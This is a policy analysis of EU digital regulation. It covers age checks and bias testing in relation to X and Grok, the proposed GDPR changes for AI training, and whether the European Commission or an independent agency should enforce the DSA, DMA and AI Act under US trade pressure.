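X is also under pressure to check its users' ages. In September 2026 Coimisiún na Meán began investigating whether X keeps pornography and violence away from children, as Ireland's online safety code requires (The Irish Times' *X faces Irish investigation over concerns children not protected from pornography* (2026)). The simplest check would be to demand a passport from every user, but X could then link each account to a real name, which could endanger people who criticise a government anonymously.

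The EDPB advises platforms to avoid methods that clearly identify users online. It adds that they should not permanently store a user's age or age range on the basis of Article 28 of the DSA alone. A better method is for a separate organisation to check the user's passport and send the platform only the answer "over 18". The organisation should not learn which site the user wants to visit. Under Article 28(3), platforms do not have to collect extra personal data to find out whether a user is a minor. This is hard to reconcile with pressure for stricter checks, because a platform can hardly tell children from adults without collecting any data.

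Vergnolle criticises X's risk reports for treating the protection of minors mostly as a matter of keeping them off the platform or checking their age. Age checks would have done little for the children in Grok's images, who could be victims without having an account.

### Bias tests and sensitive data

Suppose xAI wants to test whether Grok's filter blocks sexualised images equally well for women of all ethnic groups. It has to know the ethnic group of each woman in the test photos. Ethnic origin is sensitive data, which the GDPR generally forbids companies to use. Without this data, xAI could miss that its filter protects some women less well than others.

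Article 10(5) of the original AI Act makes an exception that lets providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to find and correct bias, but only if this is strictly necessary and other data, such as artificial data, would not work. They must also restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards. Grok's image function would not normally be a high-risk system, so the exception would not normally cover it.

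In its Digital Omnibus on AI, the Commission proposed extending this exception to other AI systems and models through a new Article 4a, according to the law firm Reed Smith. In January 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor supported the aim but wanted to limit the exception to cases where bias could do serious enough harm (IDPC's *EDPB and EDPS support streamlining AI Act implementation* (2026)). In the negotiations, both Parliament and the Council insisted on keeping the strict necessity test.

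That test makes sense here because xAI has alternatives. It could pay volunteers who give explicit consent, or use artificial faces. But artificial faces may not reveal every fault that real photos would, so a complete ban on sensitive data could leave some bias undiscovered.

### Should the EU amend the GDPR for AI training?

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act and, in a separate proposal called the Digital Omnibus, to the GDPR. Parliament and the Council adopted the AI Act changes in July 2026. The GDPR changes have not yet become law, and two of them directly concern AI training.

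A new Article 88c would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. They would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned. They would also have to limit the data they use, tell people more about it and give them an unconditional right to object.

The other change would create an exception for "residual" sensitive data, which remain in a training set although the developer tried to keep them out. *AI Act and GDPR Interplay*, a set of conference slides, notes that the exception would cover the development and operation of AI. A developer that finds such data would have to remove them. If removal took disproportionate effort, the developer would at least have to stop the model from revealing them.

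Suppose someone writes on X that a friend has cancer, and X uses the post to train Grok. The GDPR allows companies to use sensitive data that people have clearly made public themselves, but the friend did not publish this, so X would currently struggle to find a valid exception. The proposal would let X keep the trained model if it had tried to filter out health data, could not reasonably remove the post's influence, and prevented Grok from repeating the information.

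The best argument for the exception is that nobody can remove every such remark from billions of posts. If the GDPR requires this, almost every large language model breaks the law, and authorities can only ignore the breach or ban the technology. A duty that developers can meet may protect people better.

Critics fear that the exception would reward the companies that collect the most data, because sensitive data takes more effort to remove from a larger dataset. A developer could collect everything and then argue that removing the sensitive data would take disproportionate effort. The proposal tries to prevent this by requiring developers to avoid collecting sensitive data from the start, but authorities would need to check how developers chose their sources.

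Article 88c is harder to justify. Its supporters want legal certainty because national authorities could still disagree about legitimate interests. But the EDPB already accepted in its 2024 opinion that developers can rely on legitimate interests if they pass the three-step test. The new article changes little if it keeps that test, but it would favour AI over other technologies that use the same data if courts read it as a sign that AI interests should usually win. The right to object is also of limited use to people who don't know a developer has their data, such as the friend with cancer.

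The Irish authority's agreements on private messages suggest that current law can stop the most intrusive plans without blocking all AI training. Legal certainty still has some value, because several companies had planned to use those messages until the authority objected.

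## Should the European Commission hold these powers?

The main objection to the Commission's role is that it judges how platforms handle political debate while also negotiating trade with the governments that defend those platforms. The best-documented case of trade concerns delaying a decision is from competition law, and nobody has shown that such concerns changed a decision under the DSA or the AI Act. An independent agency would still reduce the risk of trade concerns influencing decisions, but EU law limits how much discretion an agency can have, and the decisions that most need independence involve the most discretion.

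### Why data protection authorities must be independent

Article 8(3) of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires an independent authority to monitor compliance with data protection rules. The Court of Justice has interpreted independence strictly in three cases brought by the Commission. In 2010 it ruled against Germany because regional governments could review the decisions of the authorities that supervised companies. The risk of interference was enough, without proof that it had happened, because an authority might adjust its decisions in advance to suit its overseers. Austria lost a similar case in 2012 because its authority's office formed part of the Federal Chancellery, and Hungary lost one in 2014 because it had ended its data protection supervisor's term early.

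The DSA requires the national coordinators to be independent, but not the Commission when it does similar work supervising systemic risk. Zenner, who advises a member of the European Parliament, and Koomen, an independent analyst, find this ironic in *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* (2026). They slightly overstate the contrast, because the EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from governments. But the commissioners adopt major decisions together, so the commissioner who negotiates tariffs with Washington can also have a say in a fine on an American platform.

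De Gregorio and Vicinanza's *The Enforcement of European Digital Regulation* considers this mix of roles especially serious for data protection, where the treaties and the Charter require independent oversight. The Charter has no such rule for systemic risk, so the present arrangement is lawful.

### The case against the Commission

The duties on systemic risk are vague, and some of them affect lawful speech. Suppose a platform's feed spreads angry criticism of a trade deal the Commission has just negotiated. If the Commission then finds that the platform has failed to protect civic discourse, even a correct decision will look self-interested. A paper from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026), warns that a regulator could use the vagueness of systemic risk for political ends.

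Some politicians already say the DSA enables censorship. Staff of the US House Judiciary Committee published a report making that claim in July 2025, and Poland's president vetoed the national law implementing the DSA in January 2026. The three DSA fines so far do not support the claim, since none was for leaving lawful opinions online.

Pressure on the Commission can distort enforcement in either direction. It might go easy on American companies to avoid tariffs, or treat foreign companies harshly to help European rivals. Companies also exert pressure through lobbying. According to Zenner and Koomen, the digital industry spent a record €151 million on it in Brussels in 2025, up from €97 million in 2021.

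### Has political pressure changed any decisions?

US pressure on the EU over these laws is well documented. In July 2026 US lawmakers urged President Trump to open a trade investigation into the DSA and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition-related law (Stanciuc 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). In October the United States again refused to lower tariffs on European steel unless the EU softened its enforcement of the DMA, according to a POLITICO report that Penfrat (2026) quotes.

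The clearest sign of influence dates from September 2025, when the Commission's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, was about to sanction Google over its advertising technology. MLex reported that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's team stopped the decision after the trade commissioner objected. The Commission still fined Google €2.95 billion a few days later.

A second case is less certain. The German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that von der Leyen had personally postponed a DMA fine on Google planned for March 2026. Zenner and Koomen present this as fact, but civil-society groups acknowledged in a protest letter to her, published by Check My Ads (2026), that nobody had confirmed it.

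The Commission did fine Google on 23 July, as it announced in *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026). It acted a day before the White House was expected to impose new tariffs and despite a warning from the US Trade Representative, according to Axios' *EU hits Google with $1 billion antitrust fine* (2026). Trump threatened more tariffs the next day. The Commission had clearly not given in altogether, but the fine came four months after the reported date and was below €1 billion. Handelsblatt had expected a figure in the single-digit billions, according to Open Markets Institute's *Over 30 Civil Society Orgs Express ‘Grave Concern’*. Outsiders cannot tell whether trade policy or legal caution explains the difference.

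For the DSA, there is only suspicion that the Commission spares American firms. Critics point to the long investigation of X. Scott (2026), in *EU's Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise*, notes that 86% of the money from DSA fines comes from two Chinese companies, AliExpress and Temu. This could be a sign of leniency toward American firms, but it could also be because the sale of unsafe toys is easier to prove than harm to public debate.

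IAI, an Italian foreign-policy institute, tried to measure the effect of American pressure by counting documents related to the DMA, and found no slowdown. There were 3.44 a month between March 2024 and Trump's inauguration in January 2025, and 4.05 a month from then until May 2026. Such a count can rule out a general freeze, but it cannot show whether the decisions became milder.

Even Bruegel, which wants an independent agency, wrote in March 2026 that there was "as yet no evidence" of incorrect enforcement under the DSA, the DMA or the AI Act, though it added that a decision not to act leaves few traces. It relies partly on research from other fields, such as a study that found US regulators were 44.7% less likely to act against banks that lobbied them. This makes the risk plausible but does not show that lobbying has had the same effect on the Commission. However, the risk alone would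 be enough under the standard the Court applied to Germany's data protection authorities.

### The case for the Commission

The lawmakers' main reasons for central enforcement still hold. The Commission can pool expertise that most countries could not afford, and it makes one decision for the whole EU. If 27 authorities each judged the same recommender system, a platform might have to run several versions of it, or might move its headquarters to the most lenient country.

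National authorities are also subject to political influence. A government may want to protect a company that employs thousands of its citizens. Zenner and Koomen mention that Ireland appointed a former Meta lobbyist as a data protection commissioner.

The courts can also correct the Commission, as they did when they annulled its decisions on Meta's and TikTok's supervisory fees. Independent bodies can be harder for courts to correct. Barczentewicz points out in *The Digital Omnibus Won’t Work Without Enforcement Reform* that the EDPB's guidelines and opinions largely escape court review, although they strongly influence how authorities apply the GDPR. But court review is a weaker safeguard against inaction, because if the Commission never opens a case, there is no fine to challenge.

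Parliament can question commissioners and, with a two-thirds majority, force the whole Commission to resign. The commissioner for technology also reports to Parliament on enforcement every year. This oversight is useful for debating priorities, but it cannot protect individual cases from politics, because members of Parliament are also politicians.

The Commission is seeking more enforcement powers. On 11 November 2026 it proposed that it be allowed to investigate breaches of consumer law itself and fine companies up to 6% of their turnover (Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026)).

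### Bruegel's proposal: an agency for the DSA

Bruegel recommends an independent agency for the DSA alone. The Commission would still designate the largest services and set broad principles. The agency would investigate companies, decide whether they had broken the law and fine them. Its leaders would have fixed terms and could be dismissed only for serious reasons such as misconduct. Funding the agency with fees from the companies could prevent politicians from using its budget to put pressure on it.

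The model for a DSA agency is the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA), which will directly supervise 40 financial groups with slightly more than 400 staff. On that basis, Bruegel estimates that a DSA agency would need 200 to 250 people to supervise 21 services. The same ratio gives about 280 people for the current 28 services. Setting up the agency would take three to four years.

Bruegel would leave the DMA with the Commission because the DMA overlaps with competition law. Bruegel also thinks it is too early to create an agency for the AI Act, because the law is still changing and the Commission needs its experts to help revise it.

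To explain why independence would help against foreign threats, Bruegel uses a simple game. The EU gains from enforcing its rules, the United States loses a little less, and a trade war costs the EU more than enforcement brings. The numbers in this table are illustrative:

| | US imposes tariffs | US does not |
|---|---|---|
| EU enforces | EU −3, US −6 | EU +2, US −1 |
| EU does not enforce | EU −5, US −5 | 0 for both |

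Tariffs make the United States worse off whatever the EU does, so normally it would not impose them, and the EU could enforce its rules safely. But if the United States convincingly commits itself to answering any enforcement with tariffs, the EU gives in, because its payoff is 0 if it does and −3 if it enforces. If an agency makes the decision and the Commission cannot stop it, the threat no longer affects the decision, and retaliation would only lower the United States' payoff from −1 to −6.

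This argument holds only if Washington carries out its threat against the Commission but not against an agency. A government that wants to look tough to its own voters might retaliate in both cases. In January 2026 the US State Department threatened the United Kingdom over an investigation of X by Ofcom, a regulator whose cases the British government does not control. Washington could also demand that the EU change the law itself, which no agency could prevent.

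### Zenner and Koomen's proposal: converting an existing agency

Zenner and Koomen want one agency to enforce the DSA, the DMA and the AI Act. They count 315 bodies at EU level with 597 mandates under 171 digital laws. The mandates cover governance and implementation as well as enforcement, and only 18 of the Commission's roughly 200 mandates concern enforcement. Yet they wrote in *Europe's Digital Rules Need an Independent Enforcer* (2026) that all 315 bodies enforce the laws. In Bertuzzi (2026), *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say*, Koomen also includes national bodies in the total. The count is good evidence that the system is complicated, but it doesn't show that a company faces 315 regulators.

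They propose three steps:

1. In 2027, a forum would bring together the existing EU bodies for data protection, platforms, AI and related fields. It could share information but not make binding decisions.
2. During the EU's 2028–2034 budget period, the European Health and Digital Executive Agency (HaDEA) would become a Digital Enforcement Agency with 450 to 500 staff, about 350 of them from the Commission.
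3. Later, the member states would change the treaties to allow fully independent enforcement agencies.

HaDEA is an executive agency, a body that the Commission sets up to run funding programmes. Zenner and Koomen chose it because it already has offices and an administration, and because few people would fight to keep it as it is. In their summary they promise "no standalone legislative proposal", but they later explain that executive agencies cannot enforce laws against companies, so the EU would have to pass a founding law. Governments that dislike new EU bodies might accept the conversion more easily, even though it would legally create a new body.

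The plan for the GDPR is the most doubtful part of the proposal. The agency could take over a cross-border case if the Commission formally found that national enforcement had failed. The Commission, a political body, would therefore decide when the agency could take a case from an independent data protection authority, which is hard to reconcile with the Court's strict reading of independence.

### Leaving more to national authorities

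Returning powers to the member states would remove the Commission's conflict of interest, but the states' record on the DSA so far is discouraging. By the end of 2024 the Commission had opened infringement proceedings against 13 of them over the DSA, and in May 2025 it took five of those to court.

*The Decentralisation of EU Digital Regulation*, by Ribera Martínez and Calderón Argüello, examined how all 27 EU countries had implemented four digital laws. For the DSA, national laws were most detailed on penalties and less detailed on other tasks, such as giving researchers access to data. The study covers what countries wrote into law, not how well their authorities work, but it suggests that enforcement of the less familiar parts of the DSA would suffer most if national authorities took over the Commission's powers. Such a change would also bring back the dependence on a company's home country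 that had slowed enforcement of the GDPR.

### What would each proposal need in law?

The main legal obstacle to an agency is the Meroni doctrine. It comes from a case in which Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged payments that two private bodies had calculated for the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU. In 1958 the Court of Justice held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers, but not wide discretion that amounts to making policy.

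The Court relaxed the Meroni doctrine in 2014. The United Kingdom had objected to a law that let the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, ban short selling (betting that a price will fall) in emergencies. The Court accepted the power because the law set precise conditions and judges could review each decision. But it still confirmed the doctrine that year, and applied it again in 2024 in a case about the EU's agency for failing banks, so Bruegel goes too far in describing Meroni as "superseded". By creating AMLA, lawmakers showed that they consider broad enforcement powers lawful, but their view is not a court ruling.

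Under the DSA, an agency could safely decide whether an advertising archive lacks required information. It is much less clear that it could safely decide whether a platform has done enough to protect civic discourse, because that requires a judgement about values. Bruegel responds that the Commission's guidelines increasingly narrow this discretion. But if the Commission writes detailed rules for the agency to apply, the Commission keeps much of its political influence over speech, and the agency would mainly protect individual cases from interference.

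| Option | Legal changes | Main legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the Commission | None | Low, provided it does not take over GDPR enforcement |
| Bruegel's DSA agency | Amend the DSA and establish the agency | Too much discretion under Meroni |
| Zenner and Koomen's agency | A founding law under Article 114, and amendments to the DSA, DMA, AI Act, GDPR and Data Act | Meroni, and Article 8(3) for GDPR cases |
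| More power for national authorities | Amend the DSA and the AI Act | Low |
| Fully independent agencies | Treaty change, which all 27 countries must ratify | Low once the treaties grant the powers |

Bruegel's proposal is the easier of the two agency plans to defend, because it changes fewer laws and focuses on the one most exposed to disputes about speech. The AI Act requires the Commission to review the AI Office's powers and resources by August 2028 and to assess by August 2029 whether the EU needs a separate agency.

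Delay is the form of interference with the best evidence behind it, and lawmakers could address it sooner, without setting up an agency. Zenner and Koomen want the agency they propose to have legal deadlines for every stage of a case. Parliament and the Council could impose similar deadlines on the Commission and make it publish its reasons for missing one.
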